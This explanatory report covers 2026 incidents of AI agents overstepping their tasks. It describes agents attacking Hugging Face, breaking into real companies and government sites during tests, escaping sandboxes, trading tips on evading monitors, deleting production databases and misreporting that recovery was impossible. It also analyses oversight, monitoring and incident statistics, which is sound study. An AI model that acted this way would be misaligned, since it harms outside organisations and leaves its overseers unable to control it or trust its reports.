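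On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

An unrelated burst of activity on 19 July led to the answer. Agents based on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to become administrators again. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. More than two and a half hours after the alert, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. Almost four hours after the alert, they took control of a machine beneath their container. A prompt response could have prevented both.

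Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory in its own investigation. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and more than three weeks after the alert of 27 June, the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

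### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, and blocked ExploitGym from running. They later removed Artifactory from the research environment. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it. OpenAI had difficulty shutting everything down, and on 29 July it found one more version from the same family still running.

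OpenAI's main security lesson is that no single barrier is enough. Its agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a service that did. The company now requires high-risk agents to run in isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so that a flaw in one layer shouldn't let an agent out. It is also extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to training and testing, which it had monitored less than its staff's everyday coding agents.

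OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have caught the activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But a lack of alerts wasn't the only problem. When a tool raised an alert on 27 June, people correctly identified its cause and let the run continue. The more important change is therefore probably OpenAI's new rule that responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

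The company also tested how much difference its ordinary product settings would have made. In ExploitGym tests, a model compromised outside systems less than a hundredth as often with the instructions and harness from the company's Codex product as with the plainer set-up it uses for research models. In another test, a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

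These results are encouraging, but OpenAI calls them preliminary and nobody outside the company has confirmed them. They also matter less when agents can share what they find. If the hundredfold reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, seven would have remained. The agent that posted the Hugging Face credentials also devised the first doctored dataset, so a single agent might still have started the attack, though with far less help afterwards.

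### How independent the outside investigation was

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise in the report.

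The investigation depended heavily on which records OpenAI supplied. The researchers began with about 80 transcripts that the company had selected and had about 285 by the end of the first visit. On the second visit, they traced a sample of messages back to their authors and found that most of the attack's activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set for a third visit, bringing the total to about 1,300, and the researchers could identify the likely author of 99 out of 100 randomly chosen messages. The two-day investigation originally planned would have given a much poorer account.

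Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the team used AI agents to search and summarise them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The researchers found that Sol made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They noticed no lies but say they might have missed some. The counts of messages and participants are probably more reliable than the descriptions of what agents intended, because the researchers could check the counts in several ways.

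The investigation's terms were too narrow for the most important questions about safety. They excluded the events in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's handling of the incident. Before the investigation, METR had published a post describing what an inquiry after such an incident could cover. The investigation left out three of those topics: whether the behaviour belongs to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour. OpenAI addresses some of these matters in its own report, which the outside team didn't see before publication and had no remit to verify.

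The researchers also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their judgments in drafting, but they stand by their conclusions. Their report is still much better evidence than a company's word alone, and it differs from OpenAI's account of the motive. But OpenAI is the only source for the decision to let the June run continue.

### Persistence

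ExploitGym contained many tasks that agents probably couldn't solve as intended. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The 22% is lower than the 30% to 40% of tasks described earlier as defective, but both figures could be right, because a model can sometimes get the correct flag on a defective task without using the specified vulnerability.

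OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when it let them reason for longer. This is close to an experiment that could separate the effect of a longer search from the effect of training, because the same model can be run with different reasoning budgets. The result suggests that a longer search leads agents to go beyond what they are allowed to do. But an agent that runs for longer also has more time to come across a board that others have set up, and joining the board isn't the same as attacking someone. The comparison would be more convincing if each agent had worked in isolation.

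Removing persistence would make an agent much less useful for difficult work. A company can more easily give agents a way to report that a task is impossible, and score honest reports higher than cheating. On 8 May, an agent would have been right to stop and say that it couldn't open the files.

### Shared discoveries

Sharing discoveries lets a group of agents complete a chain of steps that no member would be likely to complete alone. Suppose an attack needs five separate discoveries, and any one agent has a 1% chance of making each. An agent working alone has a one in ten billion chance of making all five. If 1,200 agents share everything they find, the chance that at least one makes a given discovery is over 99.999%, and the chance that the group makes all five is nearly as high.

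Real agents gain less than this, because copies of one model tend to overlook the same things. But the attack developed roughly this way. One agent found the credentials and the first doctored dataset, another reproduced the method and posted it for the rest, and a third ran the first command on Hugging Face's servers. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved in the attack before the dataset method worked, and almost all of them were involved within hours afterward.

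Tests that run agents one at a time could correctly show that a model rarely starts an attack and rarely finishes one, but they would miss the danger of running a thousand copies with a shared folder.

### Ordinary weaknesses

The agents used several zero-days, but at many other points they exploited familiar security mistakes. OpenAI had given many agents the same credential, and Hugging Face users had left their credentials in a public dataset. The agents found a login for an outside storage account in a public archive of pasted text, and the Modal customer's application didn't require a password. On 19 July, they took control of a machine through a Linux flaw that was already public.

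This supports the view of the sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor that known security methods could have prevented the attack. Each stage depended on the one before, so avoiding a single mistake might have stopped the attack, or at least slowed it. But a persistent group of agents can try many routes at once and needs only one to be open. Several organisations also made these mistakes. OpenAI could have withdrawn its shared credential sooner, but it couldn't make others protect their own credentials.

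### What one intrusion can't settle

The case can't be used to estimate how often agents make unsanctioned attacks. OpenAI hasn't published the exact number of agents it launched. If it launched 20,000, about 3.5% attacked Hugging Face. Over 90% of the agents already on the board when the attack began took part. Neither percentage is the chance that a single agent would start such an attack without others to follow. The 700 attackers copied one another's methods, so statistically they are closer to one large event than to 700 separate ones.

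The conditions also differed from ordinary use. OpenAI had switched off its cyber safeguards, the task was to exploit software, and many agents had far more time to work than a customer would normally pay for. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. A business that uses a released coding agent shouldn't expect an intrusion on this scale, even if it is just as careless with credentials.

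The case is more directly relevant to AI companies, which regularly run unreleased models without these safeguards. The transcripts show agents trying to get a better test score and help other agents, with no sign of a plan beyond the test. The intrusion still forced Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, to rebuild machines, replace credentials and keep its staff working around the clock.

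## What reviews of test and training logs found

After OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, other companies and outside researchers searched old records for similar cases. The number of incidents such a search finds depends on how agents behave, but also on how many runs the searchers cover, how many of those runs gave an agent a chance to do harm, and how reliably the searchers recognise harm in a transcript.

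### Anthropic's search for break-ins

Anthropic began reviewing its test logs on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's admission. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have obtained internet access. By 24 July, staff had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude broke into the live systems of real organisations. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

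In all six runs, Claude was working on capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular, the firm behind the simulated office where an agent forged an administrator's pass. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines online. The prompt also didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag, so if Claude couldn't reach its fictional target, it was free to try the real internet.

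Claude Opus 4.7's fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one and broke in, obtaining credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had also deleted records. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it continued the attack.

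An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's web application with well-known techniques. It stopped after identifying the machine as belonging to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise.

Mythos 5 reached the most systems. In its simulated environment, it found a fictional company's instructions for new programmers, which told them to install a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package didn't exist, so the model planned to publish a harmful one under that name and wait for the company to install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and thought it needed a phone number to get the email address. It tried and failed to find money for a phone number, then found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked.

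The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The harmful code sent the scanner's credentials to a collection point that Mythos 5 had set up, and the model used them to get into the company's database. The model had no information about the company when it published the package.

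The search missed a fourth incident. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to investigate, Anthropic noticed a set of runs with internet access that it had overlooked. In one of them, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

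That result is only partly reassuring. A search that catches each incident 47% of the time would find all four about one time in 20, and reviewers who already know of four incidents may be better at spotting similar ones. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads agents' reasoning. It would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation persuaded the monitor too. The reviewer in the large search did catch that case, but might have missed another incident with equally persuasive reasoning.

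### The choice of denominator

The first search found six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The fourth incident brought the total to seven runs in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower because Anthropic had added a vast number of transcripts in which an agent had little or no opportunity to attack anybody, not because Claude had become that much safer.

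A more useful denominator would be the number of runs in which an agent had live internet access and couldn't reach its intended target. Anthropic hasn't given that number, but it did build a simulation of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The one in 69 million figure mostly reflects how rarely an agent gets into that situation. For a company that connects its test machines to the internet by mistake, the 80% is the better figure to plan around, because it estimates how often Mythos 5 causes severe harm once it is in that situation.

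### Meta and Google

Other companies' models also broke into systems during Irregular's tests. According to the Associated Press, Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had reached the internet during a test and hacked another company. Irregular attributed this to the same fault in the test environment that Anthropic had described a week earlier. The two disclosures are therefore not independent evidence of how often evaluators make such mistakes.

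Google confirmed on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found passwords and other credentials in a public repository in the other two. These methods were basic, like Claude's, and every company involved had left a weakness that an ordinary intruder could have used.

Models from three developers have broken into real companies during one contractor's tests, so a peculiarity of Anthropic's training is unlikely to explain the behaviour. But nobody can say whether Gemini is more or less prone to this than Claude without knowing in how many runs each model had a similar opportunity and left outsiders alone.

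### Agents that were looking up facts

All these agents had instructions to break into something. Other agents attacked websites while looking up statistics. Much of the evidence for those attacks comes from people with no access to the developers' logs.

Researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, and several partner organisations searched public services that agents had used as go-betweens. One, urlquery.net, opens web addresses for its users and records what it finds. Another, Arquivo.pt, is a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on request. An agent with a restricted connection can use such a service to reach a site it couldn't otherwise open.

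*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes three attempted hacks in May and June, against the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. In each case the agents seem to have wanted data to answer an ordinary question, and turned to exploits when normal requests failed. The researchers saw no sign that any attempt worked. They link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own.

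At least one attack on a government site succeeded. On 24 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service on 18 June. The portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had seen no personal information. Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian govt website* reports that the agent gained unauthorised access to files, and calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Cable and colleagues thought the breach probably overlapped with the activity they had found. However, their records concern a different agency's site two days later and contain no successful break-in, so a review of traces on public services can evidently miss the most serious incidents.

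The next day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed American government sites. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* reports that agents had taken publicly available information from two Securities and Exchange Commission sites. OpenAI found no use of accounts or access to private data there. An agent also accessed Census Bureau data with a developer's credentials that it had found online. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* notes that the data was public and only the method of access was improper.

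A second report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), describes more than 200,000 requests made to a US Education Department site on 17 June. One included a crude attempt to make the site's database ignore its normal filters. The requests match a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark that tests whether agents can find obscure facts online. The question asks which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of pupils who reported racial harassment. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning "oai", and 99.6% of those used the codes needed for this question. The codes are strong evidence that the agents were trying to answer it. The tag suggests a link to OpenAI, though anyone can write such a tag.

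Arquivo.pt recorded 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June, from agents apparently looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of the requests (1.4%) contained an attack. The researchers say the tactics resemble those of OpenAI's agents but don't confidently attribute the attempts to the company. Canada's cyber security centre said it had no indication of a compromise.

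These events differ a good deal in seriousness:

| What the agent did | Where | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Took public data in ways OpenAI considered inappropriate | Two Securities and Exchange Commission sites | No private data or accounts |
| Used a credential that belonged to someone else | US Census Bureau | Data that was already public |
| Tried an exploit and failed | US Education Department, Library and Archives Canada, the three sites in the urlquery records | No sign of a compromise |
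| Broke in | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Unauthorised access to files, but no personal data |

Only the Australian case is a confirmed intrusion. The failed exploits are still evidence of how agents tend to act, because an agent that tries to break into a database to count school counsellors has already gone beyond its task.

### A false tip and a pause in training

An agent can also cause trouble through a public web form. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, writing that it might have information about a killing. The Associated Press reported that the message was marked as spam and never reached the police. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October and said it was changing its training.

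The agent needed no exploit or stolen password for this, so a search for break-ins would have missed it. If the tip had got through, it might have taken up detectives' time and given a family false hope. Anthropic took 72 days to notice, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga.

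OpenAI's September pause followed an event that seems to have done even less damage. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on the website names it could look up and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training and tool use by its most capable models. In *Scoop*, an Axios report, Mills (2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume only when it was confident that it had added safeguards and improved the models' alignment.

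A query to a chatbot is trivial compared with the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI was presumably concerned that an agent had again found a way out after the company had tightened its network controls. By then its review was also finding older problems, including agents that had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that the review had gone more slowly than the company would have liked.

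### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the American cyber defence agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents of this sort. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define an "SI control incident" as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the controls, security measures or policies (explicit or implicit) that an operator uses to define a task's scope or ensure human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that fell short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

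SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. It doesn't mean that the agents are cleverer than people.

In a conventional cybersecurity incident, a computer system is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system causes the harm, which may be unrelated to computers. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders. An event can be both, as with the PyPI package.

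"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. The definition excludes agents that an outsider has hijacked through prompt injection and agents that criminals run as tools. The Mitiga executive objects that this leaves victims without guidance, since a company whose data has been stolen cares little whether anyone told the agent to steal it. The exclusion makes sense for studying how agents behave unprompted, but applying it requires knowing everything the agent had read, which outside researchers like those at Transluce usually can't find out.

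Other cases are hard to classify even with full records. One could argue that Claude was following instructions, since Anthropic's operators told it to break in and named no forbidden targets. The event probably still fits the definition because of the word "implicit", as nobody runs a simulation in order to attack real companies. An operator's carelessness doesn't rule an event out either, because the agencies' examples include exploiting a weakness caused by human error. The failed attempt on the Education Department is more doubtful. It could be an incident, a near-miss or neither, depending on how one reads "significant" and "compromise", so two careful people could easily reach different totals from the same logs.

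### The published totals

Totals compiled before and after the agencies' definition range from a few dozen to tens of thousands. In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, METR documented 44 incidents in its *Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given it information about their most capable internal models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, agents in all 44 incidents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a sandbox, inventing results or covering their tracks. Inventing results can be serious, but it isn't an attack on a computer system, so the 44 can't all be counted as break-ins.

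The security company Manifold Security keeps a ledger of publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful actions their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* put the total at 59 on 30 October, covering incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. The median for all incidents is probably longer, because the ledger doesn't include those that companies haven't yet disclosed. The Mitiga executive counts about 30 incidents disclosed by the four big developers between July and October, and believes the real number is over 80. He writes that about half of the incidents reached an outside party.

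Axios reported by far the largest number. Unnamed sources told it that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The total includes failed attempts, and some cases came from tests in which the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour. Most are not known to have done any harm outside the companies.

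Tens of thousands of incidents is plausible if the definition is that broad, even with a low rate per run. Mills reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in a test where the task couldn't be solved otherwise. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 attempts, and her sources say the companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Most of these incidents would be minor, not smaller versions of the Hugging Face attack, but the number still matters because a few serious cases could easily be hidden among them.

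### Why rising totals don't give a trend

Almost all the public cases came to light after July 2026, but many of the events are older, so the dates of disclosure don't show when the behaviour began. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January. Cable and colleagues found that on 6 March agents used urlquery.net to get round restrictions, with weaker signs of this from November 2025. In a September letter to OpenAI, the American senator Blumenthal (2026) quoted one of its staff as telling *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

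Suppose agents cause ten incidents every month from January onwards, but nobody looks for them until July. Reviewers then find half of the 60 earlier incidents, and half of the new ones each month. A chart of discoveries would show none for six months, then 35 in July (30 old and five new), then five a month. Someone reading it might conclude that incidents had surged in July and then fallen sharply, although agents caused ten every month.

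Such a chart also undercounts recent incidents, because they take time to become public. If half take more than 70 days, the most recent two months will always look quieter than they were. Definitions of an incident also change over time. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a little-used German programming wiki, where they swapped tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. Someone could record that as one incident, as 15,000, or as none because anybody may edit the wiki. OpenAI said at the time that the industry had no clear standard for reporting behaviour that isn't a conventional security breach, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

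Cable and colleagues come closest to showing a real trend. In their records, agents seem to have gone from simple lookups in November to creative ways round access limits in March and attempted hacks in May and June. The researchers suggest that agents may have learned this over one or more training runs, but say the evidence doesn't prove it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents were running each month. If ten times as many were running in June as in November, rare behaviour would be far more likely to turn up even if no agent had learned anything.

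To measure a trend, a developer would have to take a random sample of runs from each month, apply the same definition of an incident and search method to all samples, and report incidents per run or per hour of agents' work. It would also have to separate runs with internet access from runs without it. The large developers have the transcripts to do this.

### Careless companies or reckless agents

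Many critics blame these incidents on the companies' poor security. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the Hugging Face attack "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and saw the same problem in Anthropic's disclosure. At first Anthropic largely agreed about its own incidents, describing them in July as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude had been told it had no internet access and seemed to believe it.

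After examining the transcripts more closely, Anthropic later said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It now finds two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. The revised account is more credible because it goes against the company's interest in defending its product.

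In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions more than twice as often as its successors. This suggests that poor containment is not the whole explanation, because any capable model placed in the same faulty environment should then behave in much the same way. The other explanation is an honest mistake about the surroundings, in which case better evidence should have stopped the attack. Anthropic tested this by rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts after editing what they could see.

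Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was on the real internet hardly changed what it did, although it became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the incident without the preceding history, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Opus 4.7 responded much better to new information, and went ahead with the attack far less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. The research model that had stopped by itself may have done so by chance, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

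A misunderstanding explains a good part of what Opus 4.7 did but fairly little of what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and METR has begun an independent investigation. Anthropic acknowledges another weakness of the simulation, which is that before doing anything harmful in it, the newer models always stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

The searches for public statistics are harder to explain as honest mistakes. If Cable and colleagues have identified the tasks correctly, those agents had no instructions to hack and no reason to think a government website was part of an exercise. A stricter network filter would also have stopped them, as it would almost any agent, but that doesn't explain why they tried.

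Weak security and model conduct both contributed, and fixing either would have prevented the harm, so a percentage split between them would mean little. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment. The distinction matters mainly for deciding what to do next, because a company can repair a faulty test environment in a day, but a reckless tendency stays with the model when customers start to use it. Anthropic thinks these behaviours are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

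Investigators need more than a description of the damage to work out what caused an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of cause: those in the system (such as its training data), those in the context (such as a prompt injection) and cognitive ones (such as a misunderstood request). It recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools so that investigators can tell these causes apart. Outsiders seldom get this information. Manifold Security found that only 24% of the incidents in its ledger came with a full account of the root cause, and 12% with the exact model and version.

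METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, search the training data for similar behaviour, and retrain models with parts of that data removed. Even this access may not reveal the cause. Anthropic searched its own training for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and couldn't identify a single root cause. It found examples of the behaviour in training runs, but they didn't become more common as training went on. More alignment training did reduce the behaviour.

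## Destroyed data and hijacked agents in everyday use

Offices and small businesses run agents under conditions very different from those in the test logs. The developer's safeguards are on, the work is usually harmless, and nobody has told the agent to break into anything. But the files are real, and the agent often has the same access as the person who started it.

### How much people leave to agents

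Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures on how closely people supervise agents. Some of the data comes from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. They timed each turn from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. For agents that customers had built on Claude, they could see only separate tool calls, so they randomly sampled 998,481 of them and had Claude classify each one from its context.

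The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. In autumn 2025, the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 25 minutes. By early January 2026, they ran for more than 45 minutes, though this figure later fell somewhat. It had risen smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks explain part of the rise. A later Anthropic study found that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

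Claude Code originally asked for permission before each action unless the user switched on automatic approval. New users switched it on in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Watching also only helps if the person can step in before the damage is done.

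Newer figures suggest that users' approvals gave little protection. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. The company therefore ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request partway through each session with a dangerous command disguised as a routine one. Testers caught it 13.6% of the time, but only about 5% of the time after seeing 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which software screens the agent's actions instead, caught 89%.

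On those figures, the software let through about an eighth as many dangerous commands as people did. The gap may be smaller in practice, because paid testers had less to lose than someone working on their own files. Anthropic also has an interest in this result, since it benefits when customers leave its agent running for longer. Still, the result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that people who must approve everything stop reading what they approve.

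#### Actions that can't be undone

In the sample of tool calls, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way. Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none, so Anthropic treats the estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest ones (87%).

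A rate of 0.8% per action adds up over a whole task. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task of 200 actions would include 1.6 on average, and about 80% of such tasks would include at least one. They almost certainly aren't spread evenly, because an agent that answers customers sends emails all day, while one that edits code may never send any. Most irreversible actions are also what the user wanted.

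Claude had only the context of each call to judge whether an action could be undone, which often depends on the system that receives it. The same request to delete a database can be undone if the hosting company keeps the data for two days, but not if it erases the data at once. Anthropic also couldn't tell live systems from tests. Its sample covers only one developer's models, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering.

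### Three accidents with legitimate access

The three best-known accidents involved agents from different companies. Each agent damaged a production system, the live system that customers or staff rely on.

| | Replit, July 2025 | Amazon Web Services, December 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Build an app, then change nothing during a freeze | Make certain changes to a system | Do a routine task in a test environment |
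| Permission | Direct access to the live database | An engineer's permissions, broader than expected | Files that included a token for the whole hosting account |
| Act | Ran destructive commands on the database | Reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | Deleted the storage volume that held the live database |
| Loss | Records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies | A reported 13 hours without a cost-tracking service | Three months of reservations, and 30 hours of disruption |
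| Recovery | The user restored the data | Service resumed; no reported loss of data | The hosting company restored the data |

#### Replit

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose customers create software by describing what they want. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and says in his account on SaaStr that he gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still deleted the data after its database queries came back empty.

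The warnings were only text in the prompt, and nothing in Replit's software enforced them. The app's test and live versions shared one database, though Lemkin had assumed they used separate ones. An agent can therefore have all the technical permissions it needs to do something its user has forbidden eleven times.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. It lacked access to Replit's documentation on restoring data, so this may have been a confident guess rather than an attempt to mislead him. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory guide described how to return an app and its database to an earlier state. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a claim instead of relying on it.

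Lemkin got the data back. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a machine-written entry in an incident database, wrongly refers to permanent data loss. Heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* reports that the data was real but the app was a demonstration, and puts his lasting loss at around 100 hours of work.

#### Amazon Web Services

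The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused an interruption at the company's cloud business in December 2025. The newspaper's four unnamed sources said that engineers had let Kiro make changes without intervening. Such changes ordinarily required a second person's approval, but according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the company treated the agent as an extension of the engineer and gave it the same permissions.

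Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the event affected one service in one region and that no customer had asked about it. It has since started requiring a colleague's review for access to production systems.

The newspaper also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon agent. Amazon said it was entirely false that a second event had affected its cloud business, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but somebody removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon said publicly that only one of those incidents involved AI.

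Both explanations of the December event can be true. The permissions made the deletion possible, but they don't explain why the agent chose it. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Comparing outages per thousand changes with and without agents would test that. Amazon hasn't published such a comparison, and it sells Kiro, so its assurance deserves some caution. The unnamed employees' claims do too, because outsiders can't check them either.

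#### PocketOS

The best-sourced case comes from PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, and its hosting company, Railway, have both described the incident and agree on the main events. Crane was using the coding agent Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when a credential didn't match (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.

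It needed a different credential for that and found one in an unrelated file. The token gave access to the whole account. Crane, quoted by The Daily WTF, says his company had created it only to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could do anything else. The deletion took about nine seconds and seemed to destroy the backups as well.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway offered tokens with narrower permissions, but he concedes that its process for creating a token didn't make this option obvious. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, while the older programming interface that the agent used deleted it immediately. The backups had only looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. Railway restored everything within 30 minutes of its chief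 executive reaching Crane, and has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. This reply, like the Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked", is weak evidence of the cause, because the model wrote it afterwards in response to an angry question. The record of commands is much better evidence, and it shows that Crane's agent used a credential nobody had given it for the task.

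### No hacking skill required

None of these agents needed an exploit. The Replit agent sent ordinary database commands, Kiro used an engineer's permissions, and Cursor's agent read a file and sent one valid request, which Railway's servers handled like a request from any authorised program. The chance of success, one of the factors multiplied to give expected harm, was already close to 100%, so better hacking ability would have added almost nothing.

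Some accidents involve no obstacle or forbidden step. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he came back to a message saying that Claude had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a set of notes. He recovered them from Dropbox.

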